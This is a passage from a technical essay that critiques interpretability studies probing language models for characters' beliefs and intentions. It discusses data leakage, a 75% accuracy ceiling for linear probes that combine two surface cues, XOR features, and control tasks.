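The errors suggest that the models were using the evidence for a simpler question, not just guessing badly. On questions with four levels, 75% of Gemma's wrong answers and 50% of Qwen's were correct answers to a shorter version of the question. You et al. then blocked the models' access to one paragraph at a time. For errors of this kind, blocking the paragraph that settled the shorter question usually had the largest effect, while blocking the one that settled the full question made almost no difference.

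Four frontier models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, averaged 20% on four-level questions when they answered directly and 60.5% when they could reason first. However, a probe usually reads the activations before any such reasoning takes place.

Many questions in older datasets have the same answer as a simpler question. In Hi-ToM, a benchmark for nested beliefs, 85% of the four-level questions have the same answer as a shorter version or as a question about the object's real location. A probe trained on labels from such a dataset could score well by detecting a simpler belief or only the object's real location.

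Even the new benchmark has a positional pattern, because You et al. designed its stories so that the deeper levels of a question depend on earlier events. GPT-6 Sol did slightly better on questions with five levels than on those with four, and You et al. suggest that naming an early location may sometimes have been enough to answer correctly.

### Leakage between training and test data

Templates also cause problems when researchers split their data into training and test sets, because one scenario yields several nearly identical items. Noor's story yields four, and each of the 12 scenarios in the wine experiment yields 16. If researchers assign items at random, most test items will have near-duplicates in the training set. The probe can then memorise facts about a scenario instead of learning something general. A grouped split prevents this by keeping all versions of a story in the same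 set.

Leakage normally inflates accuracy, but in balanced data it can push accuracy below chance. Suppose three of Noor's four items are in the training data and the fourth is in the test data. Two of the four have the protagonist label "true" and two have "false". If the test item is "true", two of the three training items must be "false". A probe that detects the scenario but can't distinguish its versions will predict "false" and be wrong. The reverse happens if the test item is "false".

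This effect should be strongest in the early layers. The probes read the last token's activations, which in the first few layers reflect little more than the nearby words in the statement. The two items that end "The milk pitcher contains almond milk" would have almost the same activations in these layers, whether or not Noor saw the swap, even though they have opposite protagonist labels. Their oracle labels are the same.

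Imagine a probe that has memorised the label of every training statement and guesses when a statement is new. With 80% of the items in the training data, a test item's twin is there 80% of the time. For the oracle label, the probe is right in all those cases and in half of the rest, which makes 90%. For the protagonist label, it is wrong in all those cases and right in half of the rest:

| Label | Expected accuracy, random split | Expected accuracy, grouped split |
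|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 90% | 50% |
| Protagonist | 10% | 50% |

A real probe would be less extreme, since it doesn't memorise perfectly. These figures are a calculation, not a result from an experiment.

It is unclear whether the published belief probes avoided this problem. Zhu and colleagues kept the benchmark's test stories out of their probing data but do not say whether their 100 random splits kept all versions of a story together. Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2024), who extended the method to 12 models in *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, do not explain in their main text how they split their probing data.

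In Bortoletto and colleagues' results, accuracy on the oracle label approached 100% within a few layers, and even the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, reached 95%. On the protagonist label, accuracy in the early layers was particularly low for most models. They attribute this to overfitting, possibly caused by spurious features in how models first encode text. A random split would explain why overfitting hurts one label and not the other. This explanation is an inference, and it applies only if the early accuracy was clearly below 50%, not just close to it. Repeating the experiment with a grouped split would test it, since early accuracy on the protagonist label should rise to about 50% if the explanation is right. Their control with shuffled labels can't test it, because shuffling also destroys the relationship between the labels of twin items.

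The high oracle accuracy may also arise because probes recognize descriptions of bad outcomes. In the BigToM stories that Zhu and colleagues print, the event in the middle usually spoils something, as when flowers wilt, coral is damaged or a cat crushes the tomatoes. The statement that is true of the world is therefore usually the one that describes the bad outcome. A probe could learn this from the statements alone and apply it to scenarios it has never seen, so a grouped split would not remove the problem.

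Leakage of this kind is unlikely to explain the 78.3% average of the best protagonist probe on Mistral-7B. If the splits were random, leakage would have lowered that score, though it could have raised the 97.8% for the oracle label.

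## How two surface cues can combine into a belief label

Pairing each story with two statements stops any single cue from predicting the protagonist label, but two cues together can still predict it. In the milk-pitcher data, two yes-or-no facts are enough: whether the character sees the change (S) and whether the statement matches the final state of the world (M).

| Last sentence of the story | Statement: the pitcher contains | S | M | Oracle label | Protagonist label |
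|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noor sees the swap | almond milk | yes | yes | true | true |
| Noor sees the swap | oat milk | yes | no | false | false |
| Noor does not see the swap | almond milk | no | yes | true | false |
| Noor does not see the swap | oat milk | no | no | false | true |

The oracle label is M. The protagonist label is true exactly when S and M are both "yes" or both "no".

A classifier could read S from the words "does not see" and M from the last-mentioned milk. Comparing the two would let it label all four rows correctly without representing any belief of Noor's. Whether a probe can make that comparison depends on the kind of probe. Zhu and colleagues trained three kinds, and the table has a different consequence for each, which they do not discuss but which follows by elementary algebra.

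### Linear probes and the 75% ceiling

Suppose a model's activations represent S and M and nothing else relevant to the label. A linear probe could plausibly detect each. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) found a consistent direction in early layers that roughly separates "Y" from "not Y". The best probe for the oracle label, which is M, was almost always right.

Write 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". A linear probe computes z = uS + vM + b and predicts "true" if z is positive. To get all four rows right, it would need:

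- u + v + b > 0 (Noor sees the swap, almond milk)
- u + b < 0 (Noor sees the swap, oat milk)
- v + b < 0 (Noor does not see it, almond milk)
- b > 0 (Noor does not see it, oat milk)

Adding the first and last conditions gives u + v + 2b > 0. Adding the middle two gives u + v + 2b < 0. These can't both be true, so the probe must get at least one row wrong. It can get three right, for example with u = v = 1 and b = −1.5, which fails only on the last row. If the four rows are equally common, the probe's accuracy can be at most 75%.

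The argument can also be made geometrically. If seeing the swap shifts the activations in the same way whichever statement follows, the four rows are the corners of a parallelogram. The two "true" rows are at opposite corners, and so are the two "false" rows. The diagonals joining each pair cross, so no flat boundary can separate the true rows from the false ones. Noise doesn't raise the maximum accuracy if it has the same distribution in all four rows, because any given amount of noise moves the whole parallelogram, and the boundary still gets at most three corners right.

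Logistic regression wouldn't even reach 75% on exactly balanced data. Half of the examples in which Noor sees the swap are "true" and half are "false", so a small increase in u helps as many examples as it harms. The same is true of v and b. The best fit sets all three to zero and gives every example a probability of 50%. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, confirmed this in a simulation. They embedded two random yes-or-no features in 64 dimensions and trained a linear probe to detect whether the two were equal. The probe scored 50.1%.

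Tiny imbalances in the training data change this result. With 80 examples of each of three rows and 79 of the fourth, logistic regression without regularisation gets only the three larger rows right, although its probabilities barely differ from 50%. With 80 examples of one row and 79 of each of the others, it gets only one row right. A random split can therefore give a probe that has only S and M an accuracy anywhere between 25% and 75%. A grouped split avoids this by keeping the training data balanced.

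### The published accuracies

Zhu and colleagues' best linear probe for the protagonist label averaged 78.3% accuracy, and their tenth best averaged 76.5%. Their 75% baseline equals the ceiling for S and M, although they did not choose it with surface cues in mind. The best head exceeds this baseline by only 3.3 points, but that margin matters more than the much larger margin above 50%.

Their results by type of story also don't look like a rule that gets three rows right:

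| | True-belief stories | False-belief stories | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule: "true" only if Noor sees the swap and the statement matches | 100% | 50% | 75% |
| Best head | 80.7% | 76.2% | 78.3% |
| Tenth-best head | 82.9% | 70.5% | 76.5% |

The published 95% confidence interval for the best head, 79.5% to 82.0%, is too narrow for the average over 100 splits to be hiding such a rule, with the probe failing on a true-belief row in some splits and a false-belief row in others. Accuracy on true-belief stories would then jump between 100% and 50% from split to split, and the interval would extend about 5 points either side of the average.

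The two averages still don't show how the probe did on each row. Its 80.7% on true-belief stories could be the average of 100% on statements about almond milk and about 61% on statements about oat milk. Researchers should therefore report accuracy for each of the four rows, and for each split as well as on average. *Polarity Composition Hypothesis* (Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2026), a study of negation, goes further. It uses the lowest score across several control conditions as the headline score for each variable, so that a high average can't hide a failure in one condition.

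The 75% ceiling also depends on the balance of the data. A linear probe of S and M can reach an accuracy of at most 100% minus the share of the rarest row, so the ceiling is 90% if that row makes up a tenth of the examples.

### The four-way probe

Zhu and colleagues also trained a linear probe to predict both labels at once, with one class for each row of the table. On the best head, the probe averaged 79.0% accuracy, where guessing gives 25%. They concluded that some heads encode both agents' beliefs together, for example by indicating whether the protagonist and the oracle agree.

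A four-way linear probe can reach perfect accuracy using only S and M. Let s and m be +1 for "yes" and −1 for "no", and let the probe's score for each class be i·s + j·m, where i and j are the values of s and m in that class. The right class then scores 2, two of the wrong ones score 0, and the last scores −2, so the probe always picks the right class. Doubling all the weights is enough to give that class a probability of 96%. The four-way probe only has to separate the corners of the parallelogram, whereas the binary probe has to put opposite corners in the same class.

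The four-way result is therefore not evidence that the model represents belief rather than the two cues. A probe can also classify whether the protagonist and the oracle agree, but this isn't evidence either, since the words "does not see" are enough for that classification.

Some heads may encode the two cues more clearly than the agreement between them. The best four-way head is in layer 12, but the ten best heads for the binary protagonist label are all in layer 10, so the layer-12 head must have scored no more than about 76.5% on the binary task. A correct four-way answer also gives the correct protagonist label, however, so the four-way probe recovers that label from the same head at least 79.0% of the time. This would be expected if S and M were available separately and the four-way probe combined them. The difference is small, though, so this is only weak evidence.

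Zhu and colleagues changed Mistral-7B's answers using a direction from this four-way probe, the one for statements that are true for the protagonist but false in the world. In terms of the cues, this class is "not seen" and "does not match". Pushing 16 heads along such directions raised accuracy on false-belief questions from 33% to 66% and lowered it on true-belief questions from 95% to 85%. Pushing along the direction from the binary protagonist probe had almost no effect. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the oracle's belief may have overpowered the protagonist's. But the four-way direction may also have worked by strengthening the signal that Noor didn't see the swap, which the model would then have used as it normally does.

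### Non-linear probes

In an appendix, Zhu and colleagues replaced the linear probes with neural networks that had one hidden layer of 256 units. Accuracy rose overall, and they suggest that some heads represent beliefs in a non-linear way.

But a network of this kind can compare S and M by itself, using only two hidden units:

h₁ = max(0, S + M − 1) and h₂ = max(0, 1 − S − M)

If S and M are both 1, h₁ is 1 and h₂ is 0. If both are 0, h₁ is 0 and h₂ is 1. If they differ, both units are 0. The sum h₁ + h₂ is therefore 1 when the protagonist label is true and 0 when it is false. The language model would only have to supply the two cues, and the probe would combine them into the label. This could explain the higher accuracy, although a more flexible probe may also do better for other reasons.

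In Lee and Kondor's simulation, a quadratic probe, which can multiply pairs of activations, scored 100%, while the linear probe scored at chance. They found a similar gap with real language models on subject–verb agreement. A subject and a verb agree when both are singular or both are plural, so the agreement label has the same form as the protagonist label. Lee and Kondor trained linear probes for features of individual words, then combined the probes' scores for a subject and a verb. They measured success by the probability that a random agreeing pair scores higher than a random non-agreeing one, which is 50% for guessing.

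| Model | Linear combination | Product of two weighted sums |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 73.3% | 90.1% |
| Pythia-160m | 74.0% | 93.0% |
| Pythia-410m | 75.5% | 95.5% |

In this experiment, the final classifier compared the two words. Its success shows that the models represent the grammatical number of each word, but not that they compute whether the two agree. A high score from a non-linear belief probe can be interpreted the same way.

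### When models combine unrelated features

Accuracy above 75% from a linear probe is harder to explain away, because the probe can't compare S and M itself. The activations must contain something beyond separate representations of S and M. That could be Noor's belief, but it could also be whether two cues agree, which the model may have computed for some other reason or for no particular reason.

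In 2024, the interpretability researcher Sam Marks found that language models do seem to represent such combinations. He studied the exclusive-or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two features is true. XOR is the opposite of agreement, so reversing the signs of a linear probe's weights turns a probe for one into a probe for the other. Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, had suggested that models often represent the XOR of two features linearly, even without an obvious use for it. Marks began the study to refute this suggestion, which he thought absurd.

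He used 1,500 statements such as "The city of Calgary is in Canada" and their negated versions. He put "Alice:" in front of half of them and "Bob:" in front of the rest. He then recorded the activations of Llama 2 13B at layer 14, at the full stop that ended each statement, and trained linear probes on 80% of the data. The XOR of "the speaker is Alice" and "the statement contains 'not'" has no natural meaning, and there is no apparent reason for a model to compute it. Yet the probe for it was perfect or nearly perfect on the remaining statements.

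Marks got the same result when he moved the names to the end, and when he used random text followed by "true" or "false" and then by "banana" or "shed". He also subtracted the average activation of the negated statements from each of them, and did the same for the statements without "not", so that no linear probe could detect "not". Probes for the XORs involving "not" still worked.

As a control, he shuffled the numbers within each of the model's weight matrices, which destroys what the model learned in training but preserves many statistical properties of the weights. Probes could still detect "Alice" and "not" in the shuffled model, but the probe for their XOR did no better than 75%. A probe can reach that level by detecting whether at least one of the two is present, which matches the XOR in three cases out of four. So the XOR depends on something the model learned, not just on having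 thousands of dimensions.

An XOR becomes linearly decodable if the word "Alice" consistently shifts the activations even slightly differently in negated statements than in others. The four corners then no longer form a parallelogram, and a flat boundary can split them into any two groups. One proposed explanation for this difference is that features share attention heads and neurons, so the presence of one slightly alters how the model computes another.

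Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, offers another explanation based on a toy network trained to detect, for every pair among 100 inputs, whether both were active. Because the neurons responded in varied ways to each pair, a linear readout could recover any logical function of the two inputs, including XOR, which the training task did not require.

If models do the same with S and M, a linear probe could exceed 75% without detecting a belief. But Marks tested features of a single short text, not whether a model combines a cue in a story with the relation between that story and a later statement, so applying his result to Noor's story is conjecture.

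### Does every combination appear?

Not everyone found these XORs. Another researcher put "Alice" or "Bob" in front of Amazon product reviews and probed a different model for the XOR of the name and the review's sentiment. Probes for the name and the sentiment were each more than 90% accurate, but accuracy on the XOR varied by layer and never exceeded 75%, the score a probe can get from the two separate features alone. The researcher described the result as preliminary, but it suggests that models don't represent every XOR linearly.

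Shah thought the XORs are usually harmless because useful features are more salient, meaning that the activations vary more along their directions. When a strong feature and a faint combination predict the label equally well, a probe will rely mostly on the strong feature. Marks's data support this. The three directions along which activations varied most included one for "not" and one for "Alice", but their XOR appeared only from the sixth direction onwards. His truth probe trained on Alice's statements also worked on Bob's, which it wouldn't have done if it had relied heavily on an XOR with the name.

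Newgas gives a related reason. In his network, the readout for an XOR needs twice as much total weight as the readout for a single input. Most regularisation methods penalise large weights, so they favour the single input.

However, this defence works only when a single feature predicts the label. In the milk-pitcher data, neither S nor M does, because Zhu and colleagues balanced them. Even a faint XOR of the two would then be the best predictor available, so training would push the probe towards it. Balancing removes single-cue shortcuts but leaves the one that combines both cues. The XOR's low salience might explain why their probes did much worse on the protagonist label than on the oracle label, though a faint or unreliable representation of belief would explain this equally well.

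### Combinations with negation

Shah also questioned whether the XORs in Marks's experiment were useless. A model often needs to combine "not" with something else, since negation reverses the truth of a statement. Marks replied that a model has no such reason to combine "true" with "banana". But Shah's objection matters for belief probes, because the usual cue for S, "does not see", contains a negation.

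Research on truth shows that such a combination can become prominent in a model's representations. The truth of "The city of Chicago is not in the United States" depends on whether the city is there and whether the statement is negated, so it is an XOR of the two. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) compared a direction that classifies affirmative statements correctly but negated ones backwards with a direction that classifies both correctly. At layer 7, the first explained about 38% of the variance related to truth and the second about 10%. By the middle layers, the second explained more than the first. The model seems to represent the underlying fact early and combine it with the negation later.

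This also shows that an XOR isn't necessarily an accident. If one of three features is the XOR of the other two, then each is the XOR of the other two, so we can't tell from the table which two a model uses to compute the third. A model that inferred Noor's belief would produce the same pattern as one that merely combined two cues.

Researchers could at least measure how strong the combination is. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) finds the two truth directions in Qwen2.5-1.5B from four averages, one each for true and false statements with and without negation. The same method would work for Noor's stories. Researchers would subtract the average activations for oat-milk statements from those for almond-milk statements, once for the stories in which she sees the swap and once for the others. (With many scenarios, they would instead compare statements that match the final state with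 those that don't.) The sum of the two differences points in the oracle direction. Subtracting the second difference from the first gives the protagonist direction, and its length shows how far the four averages are from forming a parallelogram.

Doan and colleagues provide the best evidence that models use this kind of combination. Their prompts contain an assumption, such as "John did not visit PlaceA", and a claim, such as "John visited PlaceA". The model has to answer whether the claim must be true, must be false or can't be determined. If both sentences describe the same event, the answer is "true" when both or neither are negated, which is the same rule as for S and M. In Qwen3-8B and Phi-4 Mini, they found a small set of directions that seemed to carry whether the two sentences agree in this way. They copied the activations along these directions from one prompt into another and checked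 whether the answer changed when their hypothesis predicted it would, and stayed the same otherwise. When they did this at the last word of the claim, the answer matched the prediction in at least 99.8% of cases in every control condition with matching events.

The directions also worked when "failed to" replaced "did not", so they didn't depend on a negation word. But for matching events, Doan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish a representation of the agreement from the decision to answer "true" or "false". Copying activations from prompts without a matching event gave unreliable results.

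The models were also selective about which negations they combined. When a prompt contained three assumptions, adding or removing a negation in the relevant one changed Qwen3-8B's preference between "true" and "false" 37 times as much as doing so in an irrelevant one. This is evidence against the idea that models apply every "not" to the next statement. In Noor's story, though, the "not" applies to what she sees, while the statement is about the milk. To connect them, a model must link seeing to believing or, more crudely, associate "does not see" with the outdated answer. Either would let a linear probe exceed 75% on the original stories.

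## Probes for intention and desire

Noor's belief about the milk follows from the events in her story, so writing the events also sets the belief label. Her intentions are harder to infer. She might have filled the pitcher with oat milk to please a customer or to use up an old carton, and the same sentence would describe the action in either case. Writers who want an unambiguous intention therefore add a clue, such as a stated goal or a remark about the character's personality, and the clue can become a confound.

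### Stated goals and outcomes

Many stories state a character's goal outright, with "wants to" or "plans to". *AutoToM* (2025) describes a system for inferring characters' mental states and includes a prompt for checking with a language model whether a character's goal is "clearly stated" in a story. When the goal is stated, a probe can succeed by matching the test statement to the clause after "wants to", just as it can with stated beliefs.

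Outcomes are a less obvious cue. In one story from *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026), a coach books a soccer field and tells his team they will practise outside unless lightning forces them into the gym. No storm comes, and they practise outside. The question is whether the coach wanted to practise indoors or outdoors. The correct answer is outdoors, which is also where the team practised, so a reader who follows only the events gets it right. The paper's control stories, about things like an outdated bus schedule and a woman's raincoat, can't separate what the coach wanted from what happened, but a version of the coach story in which a storm forced the team into the gym would.

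The outcome can also affect the labels. People are more likely to call a side effect intentional if it is harmful than if it is beneficial, even when the person who caused it had the same attitude in both cases (the Knobe effect). Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli (2025), in *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested three open models for this effect with 80 scenarios, half of them with a harmful side effect. In one, Bill releases a gadget to meet a deadline, knowing but not caring that it will kill babies. The models rated how intentional each side effect was on a scale from 0 to 10. All three fine-tuned models gave higher ratings to harmful effects than to beneficial ones, while the versions without fine-tuning gave the two kinds largely overlapping ratings.

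If researchers use such a model to label a dataset, the intention labels will partly record whether something bad happened, and a probe could score well by detecting harm. Using human annotators wouldn't solve the problem, because people show the same effect.

### Trait, intention and attitude in OpenToM

The most careful attempt to deal with such cues is *OpenToM* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 696 stories. In each story, one character (the mover) moves an object, and another (the observer) may or may not see it happen. For example, Sam loves a rubber duck, but Amy thinks he hates it. She is considerate, so she hides it in her backpack, and Sam sees her do it. One question asks whether Sam's attitude to her action would be positive, neutral or negative.

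Xu and colleagues drew a causal diagram of these stories, with three steps:

- The mover's preference, her personality trait and sometimes the observer's preference determine her intention.
- Her intention determines her action.
- Her action and the observer's own preference determine his attitude.

Sam knows what he likes and sees what Amy does, but he can't see her intention or her character. The correct answer is therefore the attitude that maximises P(attitude | do(action), observer's preference). The "do" means the action counts as if someone had set it from outside, so it carries no information about its causes.

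The diagram also shows two spurious routes to the answer. A model might predict Sam's attitude from Amy's intention or from her trait, since kind people with kind intentions usually do things that others welcome. Xu and colleagues broke both routes by randomly giving movers false beliefs about what the observer likes:

| What Amy thinks about Sam, who loves the duck | What she does, being considerate | Sam's attitude |
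|---|---|---|
| He loves it | Puts it within his reach | positive |
| He hates it | Hides it | negative |

If movers are wrong half the time, neither a kind trait nor a kind intention predicts a positive attitude. The attitude label then depends on comparing whether Sam likes the duck with whether the duck is now easier for him to get. Apart from neutral cases, this label has the same form as the protagonist label in the milk-pitcher data, so the same 75% ceiling applies to a linear probe that has only the two separate facts.

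Xu and colleagues also searched the drafts for wording that overlapped with the questions or gave away the answers. Their list includes "gratitude", "smile", "upset" and "out of reach". They revised 17.8% of the drafts by hand, which shows how often such stories reveal the answer when a language model writes them.

The revisions seem to have worked for the attitude questions. A Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters, fine-tuned on OpenToM, reached an F1 score of only 0.547 on them, compared with 0.328 for random guessing. If a simple cue had revealed the answers, the model would probably have learned it during fine-tuning. The same model scored 0.978 when asked whether a character thinks the object is still in its original place. The stories state whether the observer witnessed the move, which removes an ambiguity but brings back the "does not see" cue.

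Models may still use the trait even though it no longer helps. When GPT-4-Turbo mistook a positive attitude for a negative one, the mover was inconsiderate or "negativistic" (out to make the observer uncomfortable) in more than 95% of cases. Two of the three traits in OpenToM are unfriendly, so if all three were equally common in these stories, 67% of the errors would fit this pattern by chance. The observed figure is well above that baseline, but the figure for neutral attitudes mistaken for negative ones was much closer to it, at between 76% and 82%.

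None of this would make OpenToM a clean dataset for probing the mover's *intention*. In the diagram, the mover's trait causes the intention, so Xu and colleagues had no reason to break that link. They gave GPT-3.5 the trait and an initial aim, asked for three likely actions with intentions, and then asked it to choose the most considerate or the most selfish one. The word "considerate" therefore appears alongside kind intentions by design. The stories also tend to state the intention, as when Mason moves some grapes "in order to get rid of them".

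Graduate students labelled the attitudes after reading the same text that the models received. On a sample of 100 stories, agreement between three annotators was 0.862 for attitude and at least 0.990 for location. Agreement may be high because the annotators all relied on the same cue.

### Belief, desire and intention in negotiations

Jafari, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Words*, used conversations between people instead of invented stories. In one dataset, CaSiNo, two campers negotiate over food, water and firewood, and each has a private order of priority. Jafari and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict a camper's order from the activations at the last token of the dialogue. They also used LatentQA, which gives a second copy of the language model the activations at every token and trains it to answer questions about the dialogue. They tried both methods at three depths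 in Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. The best results on 100 test dialogues were:

| Method | First camper's order | Second camper's order | Both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 23% | 28% | 5% |
| LatentQA | 63% | 70% | 46% |
| Guessing, if all orders are equally common | 17% | 17% | 3% |

The linear probe did little better than guessing, and its 28% is the highest of 18 results for single campers. Jafari and colleagues infer from LatentQA's higher scores that no single activation vector holds enough of the information. But LatentQA's reader is itself a language model, so it may recover much of the conversation from the activations and infer the priorities itself. Its success would then be weak evidence of what the original model had inferred.

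Jafari and colleagues also used LatentQA and a linear probe to predict the prices that buyers and sellers had in mind in online bargaining. LatentQA explained up to 98% of the variance and the linear probe up to 62%. However, the researchers acknowledge that people may mention their prices in the conversation. The type of item might also explain much of the variance, since cars cost far more than bicycles.

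For belief, desire and intention together, they used LatentQA on NegotiationToM, a set of camping negotiations with labels for each utterance. The results for the 8-billion-parameter model were:

| Method | Desire (exact match) | Belief (exact match) | Intention (F1) | All three correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LatentQA | 38.4% | 38.1% | 66.0% | 15.2% |
| Fine-tuning on the text | 50.2% | 49.6% | 64.2% | 17.7% |
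| Step-by-step prompting | 35.9% | 17.6% | 40.5% | 5.5% |

Jafari and colleagues compare only against fine-tuning and prompting, and report neither a control task nor a surface-only baseline. They require consistent answers, which guards against lucky guesses but not against a cue that always points to the right answer. The intention labels suggest that such cues exist. Utterances labelled "Discover-Preference" should often contain a question mark, and those labelled "Describe-Need" should often contain "I need".

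Their random split of NegotiationToM may also have leaked answers from the training data into the test data. They don't say whether they kept all excerpts from one negotiation in the same part of the split, and a camper's priorities stay the same throughout a negotiation.

Li, Shi and Deng (2026), in *CoSToM*, studied the same dataset by copying activations from one layer of a model into a second, frozen copy of the model, then asking that copy about the speakers' mental states. Accuracy was usually highest with activations from the first few layers. In Llama 3 8B, accuracy on the first speaker's desires was 40.8% with activations from layer 2 and 2.4% with activations from layer 24. Li and colleagues conclude that the early layers encode theory-of-mind features. A simpler explanation is that early activations still closely reflect the words of the dialogue, so the second copy can recover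 the dialogue from them and infer the mental states itself.

### Comparisons with the words alone

One recent probe of intention does have a words-only comparison. Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, studied the intention of a person writing to a model, not that of a character in a story. Someone shares a thing they made, such as a birdhouse, and wants either recognition or criticism. The final message is identical in both cases, and only an earlier clause differs. Kwon compared a linear probe with a bag-of-words classifier, which has access to the words but not their order, and tested both on phrasings that were not in the training data:

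| Intention | Probe | Bag of words |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition or criticism, stated | 100% | 46–48% |
| The same, with an explicit request in both cases | 96–100% | 69% |
| The same, but only implied | 87–95% | 65% |
| Support or practical help, only implied | 71–86% | 57% |

The ranges cover four to six models. These results rule out a probe that depends on particular words appearing in both training and test data, but not one that detects related words, because a model's activations are similar for words with similar meanings. For example, a probe trained on "flaws" may recognise a new phrasing about mistakes. Keeping the final message identical doesn't prevent this, since the activations there can carry information from the earlier clause.

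The implied cases are closer to theory of mind. A message may describe a birdhouse as "a birthday present for my mom", which suggests that the writer wants recognition, or say that it is for a portfolio, which suggests that the writer wants criticism. Mentioning a birthday is also warmer than mentioning a portfolio, so Kwon varied warmth and intention separately. A probe trained on warm messages classified 63% to 83% of neutral ones correctly, depending on the model. Warmth therefore doesn't fully explain the probe's accuracy, although 63% is not far above chance.

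Words alone predict a related label far better, namely whether a request to a chatbot is malicious. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes that exceeded 98% accuracy on test requests from the same datasets used for training. A simple classifier that counts words and short phrases scored between 84% and 100%, mostly above 95%. The data probably explain the difference from Kwon's results. Wang and colleagues combined existing collections of malicious and harmless requests, which differ in many ways, whereas Kwon wrote the messages to minimise such differences.

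Other work varies the size of the probe instead. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) uses probes to predict an agent's next moves in a navigation task. After the agent had reasoned, a two-layer probe got 66.5% of next moves right, where chance is 25%, and a four-layer probe did no better. This is evidence that the probe wasn't solving the task by itself, but the agent may have named the move in its written reasoning. That can't explain the 45.5% that a one-layer probe got right before any reasoning.

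### One action, two intentions

A minimal pair for intention should keep the action and the outcome the same. Suppose Noor has heard that her coworker Tom loves almond milk and can't stand oat milk. She remembers this as she opens the fridge, where there is plenty of both. She makes him a cappuccino with almond milk, but a customer knocks it over before he can taste it. The second version swaps "almond" and "oat" in what Noor has heard and changes nothing else. The statement to classify is "Noor is trying to annoy Tom", which is false in the first version and, on the most natural reading, true in the second.

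The two versions contain exactly the same words, so a bag-of-words classifier can't tell them apart. But a probe could still learn that "loves almond milk" means "false". Adding two versions in which Noor uses oat milk removes that cue:

| Noor has heard that Tom loves | Milk in the fridge | Milk she uses | "Noor is trying to annoy Tom" |
|---|---|---|---|
| almond | both | almond | false |
| oat | both | almond | true |
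| almond | both | oat | true |
| oat | both | oat | false |
| oat | only almond | almond | false |

In the first four rows, a probe can succeed by detecting whether the milk Tom is said to love differs from the milk in his cup. This shortcut fails on the fifth row, where Noor expects Tom to dislike the coffee, as she does in the second row, but has nothing else to give him. A probe that detects the mismatch, or the reaction Noor expects, will give the same answer for both rows. To separate them, a probe has to respond to the fact that in the second row Noor could have used the milk he likes and chose not to.

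## Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang designed the control task for studying grammar. It uses random labels to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. Researchers have since adapted it to study beliefs, but the adapted version measures something different.

### Random labels for words

Hewitt and Liang's main example is part-of-speech tagging, where a probe labels each word in a sentence with one of 45 tags, such as "singular noun" or "adverb". They built the control task in three steps:

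- For every distinct word in the vocabulary, they drew one of the same 45 tags at random, following the frequencies of the tags in the real data.
- They gave that tag to every occurrence of the word, whatever the sentence. If "milk" draws "adverb", it is an adverb everywhere.
- They trained the same kind of probe on the same activations with these labels, and tested it on new sentences.

They then defined

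selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

The random tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can learn them only by identifying each word from its activations and memorising its tag. This works for words that appear in both the training and test sentences, because a word such as "milk" has the same tag in both. On words that appear only in the test sentences, the probe can do no better than chance.

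Hewitt and Liang probed the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018:

| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, far fewer units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The first two probes are equally good at the real task, but the non-linear one could also memorise an arbitrary tag for most words. Its score on the real task might therefore depend heavily on memorising each word's usual tag. Shrinking the hidden layer made memorising harder and barely reduced accuracy on the real task. Dropout, then the most popular way to limit a probe's complexity, did not reliably help.

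Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes can identify individual words more easily from the first layer, which could explain its slightly higher accuracy.

The non-linear probe also often mistagged "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, although the correct tag is singular. Hewitt and Liang suspect that it detected the plural ending and the proper noun separately and then combined them. A non-linear belief probe that compares two surface cues would be combining features in a similar way. The control task is only an indirect test for this, because it measures how well a probe memorizes single words rather than how well it combines features.

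### Permuted labels for beliefs

Belinkov points out that control tasks suit properties of words and that it is less clear how to extend them to properties of sentences. A belief label applies to an even longer text, a whole story paired with a statement.

Bortoletto and colleagues extended the method by randomly shuffling the protagonist labels across examples, then training and testing probes on the shuffled data. They worried that probes with thousands of parameters might fit irrelevant patterns, especially in larger models. They used six Llama-2 and six Pythia models, including versions fine-tuned to follow instructions or chat. Their probes read the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output, at the last token.

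| Model | Label | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | oracle | 95% |
| Larger models | oracle | close to 100% |
| Llama-2-13B | protagonist | about 80% |
| Pythia-12B | protagonist | about 60% |
| Control probes | protagonist, permuted | about 50% |

Accuracy on the protagonist label rose with model size and with fine-tuning. Fine-tuning added up to 29 percentage points for Llama-2-7B and 26 for Pythia-6.9B, but the gain was marginal for Llama-2-70B. Bortoletto and colleagues think Llama-2 did better than Pythia because it was trained on nearly seven times as much text.

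As a second control, Bortoletto and colleagues reduced the number of parameters by training new probes on only the top 2, 10, 100 or 1,000 principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. These probes generally kept most of the original accuracy. Permuting the labels again gave chance accuracy, this time with 100 and 1,000 components. The researchers conclude from the two controls that the probes capture structured belief representations rather than spurious correlations.

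### A one-word detector passes the test

Permuting the labels breaks their link to the characters' beliefs, but it also breaks their link to every surface cue. Imagine 100 stories like Noor's, each with a single statement describing the world after the change. The character sees the change in 50 of them, so the protagonist label is "true". The other 50 contain the words "does not see", and the label is "false". After a random permutation, the labels fall roughly like this:

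| | Real labels | Permuted labels |
|---|---|---|
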